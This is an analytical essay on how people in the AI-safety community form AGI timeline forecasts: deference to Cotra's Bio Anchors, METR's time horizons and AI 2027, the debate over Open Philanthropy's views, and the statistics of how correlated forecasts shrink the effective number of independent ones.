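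Emrik's sources illustrate what a list of names leaves out. Matthew Barnett's writing persuaded Emrik to expect AGI later. Barnett argued that humans owe their power mainly to accumulated culture and technology, and that economic pressures favour narrow AI services over general ones. Emrik also moved towards earlier dates, partly after noticing some possible quick improvements to AI and partly because several people, including Yudkowsky, thought AI was coming soon. Emrik had to guess at their reasons and was "likely forgetting some people". A survey with three spaces for names might have recorded Barnett, Yudkowsky and "myself" without showing that the first two moved Emrik's forecast in opposite directions or that only Barnett supplied an argument.

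Emrik says someone has "destructively deferred" when she throws away her own model and adopts the estimate of a person she thinks is smarter. Her date may become a little more accurate, but she no longer knows what should change it. A person who still has a working model can name events that would make her expect AGI earlier or later. Asking the people who answered "myself" to name such an event would have been a useful check on their answer.

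### Since 2022

No later survey of forum users, forecasters or AI safety workers seems to have asked where their timelines come from, so the 2022 answers are probably the latest of their kind. They are badly out of date, because respondents gave them shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and years before METR published its time horizons or Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*. Forecasts have changed a lot since the early 2020s. Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060 in 2021, and by mid-2024 his median for AGI, a different threshold, was 2035. People who relied on Cotra in 2022 may now rely on her newer forecasts, on other people, or on their own judgment.

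Newer surveys collect forecast dates. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, held on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025, the median answer for when AI will do the intellectual work of human experts was 2035. The organiser suspected that people working on AI were more likely to vote and had shorter timelines. One participant, whose vote would have counted as much as that of someone who had studied the question for months, wrote that 25 years seemed about right but that he had "zero expertise" and was "rubbish at prediction".

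A few participants did mention their sources. The organiser expected AI to throw the world into upheaval six years before AGI, and said this was partly because of Epoch's modelling of economic growth. One commenter extrapolated METR's graph of the tasks that AI can complete. That graph didn't exist in 2022. These remarks are scattered, but they suggest that a new survey would turn up a different list of sources.

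The most thorough recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also doesn't include whose forecasts its respondents rely on in its published findings. It covers predictions made in April and May 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050, fifteen years later than the forum users' median. The panel had a stricter definition of AGI, and its members may also read different people. The institute also analysed the panellists' written reasons, which might reveal some of their sources.

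In 2022 a commenter called aaron_mai proposed to Clarke a study that could show how people defer as well as to whom. He would ask people for a probability, tell them someone else's, and ask for theirs again. He would then compare their answers with a simple rule, which is to multiply one's own odds by the other person's. Someone at 30% who hears 60% would multiply 3:7 by 3:2 and end at 9:14, or about 39%. If she heard 40% instead, she should drop to about 22%, because a forecast below even odds counts as evidence against. Someone who simply moves towards the forecaster would go up. The rule assumes that the forecaster began at even odds and has separate evidence, so a person who broke it might be deferring badly or might have noticed that the forecaster was repeating somebody else. Nobody seems to have published such a study on AI timelines.

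## How a few reports and forecasters shaped the community's dates

In the 2022 survey, forum users named Cotra more often than any other outside source. She had published a method that other people could run with their own numbers. METR's measurements and *AI 2027* now seem to play a similar role. Cotra's report provides a framework, METR's measurements provide a trend, and *AI 2027* provides a story with dates.

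### Cotra's Bio Anchors report

Cotra wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, at Open Philanthropy in 2020. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. She then asked how much computation it would take to train such software with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford that much.

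Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train advanced AI by making several comparisons with biology. The lowest estimate starts from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and comes to about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. Another starts from the size of the brain and assumes that the software must learn from tasks that take a long time to finish, which raises the figure to about 10³⁸, ten billion times as much. The highest adds up the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted these comparisons by how plausible she found them. She then projected cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford the training run. She put the probability at about 10% by 2032, 50% by around 2050 and 78% by 2100.

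Some of the inputs to Cotra's report rested on little evidence. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. The main study she used had found a halving every 16 months on an image-recognition task. She knew of one other study but chose not to examine it in detail. She relied instead on Christiano's reading of it, which put the halving time between 13 and 36 months. Over ten years, halving every 16 months cuts the computation needed about 180-fold, while halving every three years cuts it tenfold. Many people deferred to Cotra's report, and she had partly deferred to Christiano on a number that made a large difference to its date.

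Kokotajlo changed the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He thought her report was the best thing written on timelines and that every discussion of them should begin there. Yudkowsky later objected that if the same method can yield 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and then look for inputs that fit it. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

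Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. She said most of the change came from thinking more and talking with people, and less of it from events in the world. She no longer holds the 2040 median either. According to Mother Jones, she told readers in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and she also called for far more and better evidence.

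### METR's time horizons

METR measures the time horizons of AI models but does not forecast when AGI will arrive. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do them. They then run each model on the tasks, fit a curve of its success rate against task length, and read off its time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. When METR first published time horizons in March 2025, they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

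Anyone who wants a date from these figures has to choose a growth rate and a length of task that counts as AGI. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If AGI needs a working month, about 167 hours, the horizon must double 3.8 times. If AGI needs a working year, about 2,000 hours, it must double 7.4 times. The dates then come out as follows:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
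|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One working year | Summer 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Two people can therefore rely on the same graph and disagree by three years. They will still tend to change their minds together, because each new model moves both estimates in the same direction. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, as Naam argues, both estimates will also be wrong in the same direction. METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which makes the graph less useful now that the trend is at its most striking.

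The AI Futures Project built METR's horizons into the first version of its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025. In April 2026, while the model still depended on them, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Other people draw on both METR's work and Cotra's. One AI safety researcher wrote in late 2025 that, if forced to give an opinion on timelines, he was most influenced by METR's horizons and work descended from Bio Anchors.

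### *AI 2027* and its updates

In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the date came first, and the authors published models alongside the scenario to support it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They then tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail.

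The scenario and METR's first graph came out within weeks of each other, but work on the scenario began much earlier. Kokotajlo and his colleagues started the first draft in January 2024. His median had been 2027 since December 2022, more than two years before METR's graph, according to the AI Futures Project's history of its authors' forecasts. METR's data did go into one of the scenario's two supporting models, which extrapolated time horizons. The other model estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering benchmarks and how long it would then take to reach a superhuman coder.

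By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, its lead author had already moved to 2028. The record for AGI, which here means roughly Top-Expert-Dominating AI, looks like this:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
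| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

All of these forecasts are out of date, but the AI 2027 scenario has lasted longer as a benchmark for progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that the quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the project put the pace at 70–90% and treated the comparison as a forecasting method in its own right. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

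The August update added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was then 2x, that the part above 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The part above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to about May 2028.

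The company surveys Kokotajlo used, after a correction, suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would have led to a date of November 2027. He settled on five months partly because, as the AI Futures Project explains, he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both sensed that growth was slower. A reader who adopted Kokotajlo's date would therefore have adopted some of their opinion too, although the project was unusually open about this in its update.

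Kokotajlo was struck that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods "independently" gave almost the same date. The methods use different data, but the same authors chose the inputs for all three. They said they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but might still have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed.

A reader of the August update by Lifland and colleagues commented that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's was now less than two and a half years away. A member of the team replied that this was causing him "angst" and that they should discuss it more among themselves. Another commenter preferred forecasting groups to keep a variety of views "without pressure to conform", at least until one forecaster had clearly done better on resolved questions.

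Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led them to converge on 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. METR had estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their larger model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

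These are the project's most recent dates, and not everyone who read METR's report accepts them. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

The forecasters who attract deference now mostly expect AGI soon, but in 2020 the median forecast in the best-known report was thirty years away. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked people to refute his account of that period. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists in Oxford in particular, had held timelines that were too long and had underestimated the probability of AI destroying humanity. In his view, they had reached these beliefs by bad reasoning, and the organisation had let them control funding and promoted them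 at the expense of saner ones.

He also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence from before ChatGPT that somebody with shorter timelines had decided where substantial money went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such a view. Evidence that people inside the organisation had argued for shorter timelines would not count.

Some replies disputed who had believed what. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, recalled that Toby Ord's median forecast in 2017 was about 15 years. MacAskill thought his own view at the time had been wrong, but asked people not to treat him as representative of Oxford. His impression was that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report, and that several of its close advisers had timelines of 10 to 20 years.

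Ord had better evidence than memory, because in 2017 he had asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, to draw their probability distributions for AGI. They did not see each other's drawings during the exercise. Their eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these is 2034, and leaving out any one person does not change it.

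This is close to the remedy that Banerjee suggested for herding, since nobody could copy a colleague's curve. But the exercise prevented copying only while people were drawing. The participants worked at the same institute, and MacAskill remembers 2017 as the year of a "timelines scare", when two leading AI safety researchers argued for five-year timelines. Five of the eight medians fall between 2032 and 2035, which might reflect shared evidence or earlier conversations. Still, the spread from 2024 to 2079 shows that working together had not produced a consensus.

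Ord thinks the dates have held up well. A commenter called titotal objected to such judgements because AGI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows which timelines were bad. Matthew Barnett, whose own argument for later dates had once persuaded Emrik, pointed out that Cotra was forecasting a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, a much stricter threshold than most people have in mind for AGI. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for that event, and his own was about 2045. Part of the apparent error in Bio Anchors may therefore come from readers repeating its date without its definition.

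Cotton-Barratt agreed that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the disagreement but thought he had overstated it. He had seen the reports as honest attempts to work things out in public, and although he disagreed with parts of them, he valued that anybody was arguing in such detail. Yudkowsky replied that Open Philanthropy's staff had been earnest but wrong. He thought they had not realised how hard it is to keep beliefs about timelines from being influenced by what pleases funders and friends.

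The argument over whether Open Philanthropy's timelines affected its grants took place mostly on LessWrong, in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One researcher, who had worked at an institute that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted that "~30 year median timelines" fairly summarised its position around 2020. But he thought this had made little difference to its grants for technical research, because funders prefer to act on the possibility that AI comes soon, since their money can do more in that case. Another commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had been aimed at timelines shorter than thirty years. He cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that he gave AGI before 2036 more than a 10% chance and that this was important to his ranking of the cause.

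A funder whose median forecast for AGI is well over twenty years away should sometimes still choose most of its grants with an earlier arrival in mind. Suppose it gives a 20% chance to AGI within twenty years and thinks a grant would do five times as much good in that case as in the later one. The early case contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the grant's expected benefit, and the later case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Open Philanthropy could therefore have stated long timelines without basing its spending on them.

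Yudkowsky replied that this did not remove the pressure on researchers, who know implicitly "where their bread is buttered". But the researcher from the funded institute recalled that when he asked somebody at Open Philanthropy what they believed, they refused to answer because they didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. Nobody in the thread listed grants by the timelines that motivated them, which would have been the most direct evidence. Open Philanthropy's headline belief was roughly what Yudkowsky said it was. His claim that this belief steered the money has much less evidence behind it, and the people with the closest knowledge mostly contradicted it.

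The evidence is stronger that Open Philanthropy influenced other people's beliefs. The researcher agreed that some communities had deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy's views, and guessed that this was more because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers than because it had money. He added that rationalists defer to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer. Open Philanthropy also published other analyses, including two by Tom Davidson, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) and a 2023 report on how quickly AI might take off. According to the researcher, the first implied much longer timelines than Cotra's and the second much shorter ones. But people who spoke of "the Open Phil view" usually meant Cotra's estimate of 2050.

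### What stayed private

In a reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter described evidence that never reached the community. The commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that if they spoke openly, other actors would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous.

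This is one person's memory of an event that nobody has identified, so it is weak evidence on its own. It agrees with MacAskill's impression that people around Open Philanthropy expected AI sooner than the date in its best-known report. If advisers with short timelines kept quiet while a report with a long one circulated, an outsider who averaged every public date would have ended up with too late a date, even if each public forecaster was honest. Similarly, the funder's refusal to tell grantees its beliefs stopped them from copying those beliefs, but also kept them from learning whatever the staff knew.

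### Garfinkel on deference to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has faced much the same criticism that he made of Open Philanthropy. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's views too much weight. Garfinkel worried that many readers were raising their own estimates of the risk because someone with Yudkowsky's reputation thought AI would very likely kill everyone. He saw no reason to trust Yudkowsky substantially more than others who had thought about AI risk for as long.

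Garfinkel's evidence was Yudkowsky's record of dramatic forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, which limits how much it shows about his later judgement. Garfinkel also concentrated on the failures, while a fair test of whether to defer to Yudkowsky would compare his hits and misses with those of others a reader might defer to.

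In the 2025 dispute, one of Yudkowsky's critics compared his forecasts with Cotra's. The critic inferred that Yudkowsky's median was between 2028 and 2030 from his even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and from a joking post in December 2022 about whether newborns would live to see kindergarten. He guessed that Cotra's 2020 estimate for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy would have been about 2056. If such an AI comes before about 2037, Yudkowsky will have been closer. The critic gave that a 55% chance, which put Yudkowsky very slightly ahead. Yudkowsky objected that he had mainly been saying that nobody knew. The comparison shows that the record is still of little use in judging which of them deserved the deference.

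### Deference and shared evidence

When many people move their forecasts earlier at the same time, they may be copying a forecaster or responding to the same news. Their probabilities would change differently in each case.

Suppose Lena, Marco and Nadia give AGI by 2035 a chance of 10%, 50% and 80%. A test result appears that all three consider three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. Each should multiply their odds by three. Now suppose instead that a forecaster they all respect announces 60%, and each moves halfway towards it.

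| Person | Before | After the shared result | After moving halfway to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Marco | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| Nadia | 80% | 92% | 70% |

The shared result moves everybody in the same direction, while deference pulls them towards the forecaster's number. Nadia was already more confident than the forecaster, so deferring makes her less confident. People who defer should also end up closer together, and how far each person moves should depend on how far from that number they started.

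Shared evidence and deference should also change forecasts at different times. If people are responding to shared evidence, they should change their dates soon after it becomes public, whether or not a prominent forecaster has commented. If they are deferring to a forecaster, they should change their dates after the forecaster speaks, even when nothing else has happened, and change them back once they hear that the forecaster has done so.

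Medians can mislead in this test, because the same evidence moves a late median by more years than an early one. In 2021 Lifland's view was roughly Karnofsky's, with more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of 2060. In July 2022, after AI models did far better than he had expected on two benchmarks, he gave about 20% by 2036 and moved his median to about 2050. His odds for 2036 had at most slightly more than doubled. If someone who started at 50% for 2036 had raised her odds by the same factor, she would have reached no more than 69%, and her median would have had less room to move. Lifland's median would then have seemed to be catching up with hers, even though both had responded equally to the same evidence.

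### The move to shorter dates

Lifland's change in July 2022 looks like a response to evidence. He named the results, which were public, and he had forecast them himself and been wrong. The reasons for his next changes are more mixed. He thinks GPT-4 probably moved him to 2038 by January 2024, perhaps together with further thought about Cotra's revision. He cites no result for his move to 2035 in mid-2024, and attributes it at least partly to the people he was spending time with. That is consistent with deference, though he may also have been picking up arguments from them.

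Kokotajlo's early changes to his forecast don't fit deference to Cotra. He moved from about 2050 to about 2030 during 2020, the year she published a median of 2050. Her framework influenced him, but it led him to an earlier date than hers.

In 2025 the leading forecasters moved the other way, to later dates. Kokotajlo went from 2028 to 2030 and Lifland from 2031 to 2035, while *AI 2027* was at its most famous and METR's time horizons were still rising. Lifland cited corrections to their model and signs that AI was helping programmers less than people supposed. Kokotajlo cited a conversation with Greenblatt, whose reasoning he broadly agreed with. These changes are good evidence that neither forecaster was simply holding on to the date that had made them well known. They are weaker evidence that the two were independent of each other, because both worked on the same model and a correction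 to it would move both forecasts.

April 2026 is a clearer example. Both forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder moved earlier by a similar amount in the same quarter. This could happen without either deferring to the other because they had put similar data into a model they built together.

The November 2026 change is the largest so far, and its timing is unusually clear. METR published on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project responded on 10 November. In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Both now expect it in 2027. Lifland, who had the later date, moved further, and both attributed the change mainly to one new report. This is what we would expect if they were responding to the same evidence.

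The surprise at METR supports the same conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People rarely reach an estimate like 2x by conforming to colleagues who all expect a lower one.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only a little. He says he had already made the large update, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting about their own work, and that others should have made it months earlier. Six weeks earlier, the documentation for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If much the same information changed people's forecasts in November but not in September, their response depended partly on the source. That can be reasonable, since AI companies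 have an interest in appearing to advance quickly and METR has a reputation for caution.

Outside forecasters had to rely even more on trust because Anthropic's redactions kept them from checking the estimate. They shared evidence with one another, but all deferred to four METR researchers on the most important figure.

Only a few forecasters have left a dated record with reasons, so there are only glimpses of how the many people who don't publish forecasts arrive at a date. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update compared himself with two forecasters before working out what he thought. He first described his views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking more closely at his own numbers, he found that he was close to Lifland on both of the thresholds he had in mind, and remarked that his views weren't very stable.

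Even the sceptics belong to this circle. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6% chance to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, and thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion. Exchanging drafts probably improves everyone's arguments, but it also makes it harder to find a published forecast that the best-known forecasters have not influenced.

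A correction would reveal more about who is deferring than another acceleration would. If METR lowered its estimate to 1.3 times, which is within its own range, people who reasoned from the estimate should move their dates later within days. People who only took 2027 from Kokotajlo or Lifland would move their dates when those two did, and some would probably keep saying 2027.

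## How many independent forecasts a correlated community contains

People who publish AI timelines use much of the same evidence, share some of their models and sometimes change their dates after talking to each other. Averaging their forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error they all make. The accuracy of the average therefore depends on how similar the forecasters' errors are as well as on how many forecasters there are.

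### Averaging forecasts that err together

Suppose that *n* people each name the year in which they expect AGI. Each is as likely to be too early as too late, and their errors have the same variance, σ², which is the average squared error. The correlation *r* between two people's errors is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if they always miss by the same amount in the same direction.

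To find the variance of the group's average, start with the sum of everyone's errors. Each person contributes σ². Each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of people adds *r*σ², because the two errors tend to go the same way. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which gives:

variance of the average = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

An average of *m* independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. The two variances are equal when:

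*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

This *m* is the effective number of forecasts. If *r* is 0, *m* equals the number of people. If *r* is positive, *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many people join. If the 91 people who answered Clarke's survey had each given a date, and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the effective number would be 91/28, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 91 people | Upper limit |
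|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 48 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The limit exists because each error has a shared part, with variance *r*σ², and a personal part, with variance (1 − *r*)σ². Averaging shrinks only the personal part. If each person's forecast is typically off by ten years, the average of 91 independent forecasts is typically off by about one year. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by about five and a half years, and adding a million more people would hardly reduce that.

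Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. In the table, going from 10 people to 91 at a correlation of 0.3 adds only about half an independent forecast.

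The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair of people has the same correlation. Without those assumptions, an additional forecast can add nothing. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines what an additional expert contributes when her errors correlate with those of the experts already consulted. For example, Clara's forecasts might typically miss by four years and David's by eight. If their errors are unrelated, someone combining their dates does best by giving David's one fifth of the weight, which cuts the typical error to about 3.6 years. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight for David's date is zero, even if he and Clara have never met.

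If the correlation is 0.8, David's best weight is minus one third, so when Clara says 2035 and David says 2041, the newcomer should guess 2033. David tends to miss in the same direction as Clara but by more, so his later date suggests that both are too late. These weights bring the typical error back down to 3.6 years. But if the errors were unrelated, a newcomer who used the same weights would typically miss by six years, which is worse than copying Clara.

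### Counting sources instead of people

When people take their dates from a few sources, it is easier to count the sources. Suppose each member of a group repeats one source's date, and the sources are independent and equally accurate, so that each source's date has variance σ². The variance of the group's average is then σ² times the sum of the squared shares of the group that follow each source. The effective number of forecasts is one divided by that sum. Economists use the same sum to measure how concentrated a market is.

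A hundred people who split evenly among four sources count as four independent forecasts. If 70 of them follow one source and 10 follow each of the other three, the squared shares sum to 0.52, and the group's average counts as only 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Averaging the four sources' dates with equal weight, instead of averaging the people, would still give four.

The 2022 survey of forum users shows how much the number of independent forecasts depends on what counts as a separate source. The shares below are illustrative, chosen to fit the ratios Clarke described, and exclude respondents who named themselves. Cotra receives 20% of the answers, and Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky receive 10% each. Eight less often named sources, including MIRI and Cotra's own Bio Anchors report, receive 5% each.

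| How to count the sources | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All thirteen are separate | 20% | 10 |
| Clarke and McCaffary's groups, with the six ungrouped sources separate | 45% | 4 |
| The same, but three of those six also follow the Open Philanthropy group | 60% | 2.5 |

The second row uses the Open Philanthropy and MIRI groups that Clarke and McCaffary made. The third row is based on Clarke's suspicion that some of the less popular sources defer to the popular ones. He didn't say how many, so three is a guess.

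Respondents named themselves roughly as often as they named Cotra. The 4 in the second row would rise to just under 6 if everyone who named themselves had a separate view, and would fall to about 3 if they had all really relied on the Open Philanthropy group.

These figures also depend on the assumptions that respondents gave equal weight to each name they listed, that sources in the same group have identical errors, and that errors in different groups are uncorrelated. The last assumption overstates the groups' independence, because all of them were watching the same AI systems. If errors in different groups had a correlation of 0.3, the figure of 4 would fall to 2.1.

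### Counting one source three times

People who think in probabilities can make a related mistake by counting the same evidence more than once. A listener starts at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2035. One source has evidence that is four times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, which should take her to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three people who all got the evidence from that source tell her about it. If she treats them as independent, she multiplies 4 by 4 by 4 and reaches 64 to 1, or 98%. Across many such questions, she would expect to be wrong about once in 65 times but would actually be wrong once in five.

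She can avoid most of this error without being sure that they copied. Three people who copy a source that is right 80% of the time will all be wrong 20% of the time, while three people who are each right 80% of the time and work separately will all be wrong less than 1% of the time. If she thinks these two situations are equally likely, their agreement should make her about 86% confident. Even a 10% chance that they copied should limit her confidence to about 95%.

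Partial dependence falls in between. If the errors follow a bell curve, she can raise the odds from one source to the power of the effective number of independent forecasts. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 1.9 independent forecasts. If each person's evidence alone justifies odds of 4 to 1, their agreement justifies odds of about 13 to 1, or 93%. At that correlation, no number of such people could justify odds of much more than 100 to 1.

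### Why forecasts err together

Deference is the most obvious cause of correlated errors. Someone who adopts Kokotajlo's date also adopts whatever error is in it. But forecasters who have never heard of each other can also make the same mistakes.

The history of the AI Futures Project's forecasts gives a reason for most changes in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI. Some of these show how two people's dates become linked:

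| Date | New median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Lifland, 2032 | Early versions of the team's timelines model, and higher scores than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo, 2028 | Mainly an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between mastering benchmarks and automating real work |
| April 2025 | Lifland, 2031 | The two models that accompanied *AI 2027* |
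| July 2025 | Lifland, 2033 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo, end of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Lifland, 2035 | Early results from the team's next model |

Five of the six rows include a model or argument that Lifland helped develop. In 2026 the recurring inputs were METR's time horizons and, later, its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

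Shared evidence can be hard to tell apart from deference because both bring forecasters' dates closer together. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how to combine the opinions of experts who have seen some of the same evidence. Suppose three forecasters each average four equally good pieces of evidence, three that they all share and one that the others haven't seen. Averaging their forecasts gives a result worth only 1.2 independent forecasts, because the three shared pieces get most of the weight. If the forecasters listed their evidence, a reader could weight all six pieces equally and get the equivalent of 1.5 independent forecasts.

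Forecasters who use the same model structure can share errors that new data won't fix. In January 2026 Lifland put his median for an Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the team's model did, and his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. He made the second change because the model left out AI's effect on hardware research and on the wider economy. Anyone who entered their own numbers into this model would leave out the same effects, so two people's forecasts could both be too late even if they disagreed about every number.

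A survey's definition of AGI can shift the whole group's dates. In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected forecasts from 59 people attending a small summit on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Several respondents said they had given later dates because this definition included physical work, and one said he would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The 2033 median is therefore probably too late as a forecast for AI that can do office work, and asking more people the same question would not correct this.

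Selection into the community can also create a shared error, even if nobody influences anyone else. Suppose the dates people would reach on their own form a bell curve centred on 2045, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and only those with dates before 2045 find AI urgent enough to work on. The average date among the people who join is then 2033. If 2045 is correct, the community's average is twelve years too early.

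These numbers are invented, but the forum user titotal made the same objection to the survey of leaders. Titotal added that people who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and go to other events. Another commenter complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for sharing a cluster of views, and guessed that this cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic implied.

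Selection is hard to separate from definitions in practice. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of the median dates for full automation of tasks or occupations fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120, while half of the leaders' dates fell between 2031 and 2036. One commenter attributed the difference mostly to who was surveyed. Another thought the easier threshold of 90% of jobs explained much of it.

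Some shared error comes from events that nobody could foresee. A war or an agreement to pause AI development could make almost every forecast too early. Forecasters can't remove this error by thinking more independently, and it limits how accurate their average can be.

### How large the correlation might be

No one can yet calculate *r* directly for AGI dates. AI hasn't reached the thresholds these forecasters use for AGI, so the errors in their dates are still unknown. Even once it does, a single event will provide little evidence of how often their errors coincide.

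Short-range forecasts offer more chances to check whether forecasters' errors are correlated. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that both he and "the crowd" had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, so averaging many forecasters had not removed the error. A researcher could calculate the correlation from many such questions, though it might differ from the correlation for AGI dates.

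The spread of people's dates also helps show how much of their error is shared. Shared error moves everyone's date together, so the dates differ only because of personal error. If a group's dates are much closer together than each member's own uncertainty would suggest, and members judge their uncertainty correctly, the shared error must be large.

The middle half of the leaders' dates spans five years, which for a bell curve means a standard deviation of about 3.7 years. The median date for a 25% chance of AGI was 2030, three years before the median date for a 50% chance. On a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 years for a typical respondent's own forecast. The personal part of the variance is then (3.7/4.4)², or about 70%, which leaves an *r* of about 0.3. At that correlation, the 59 leaders are equivalent to about 3.2 independent forecasts.

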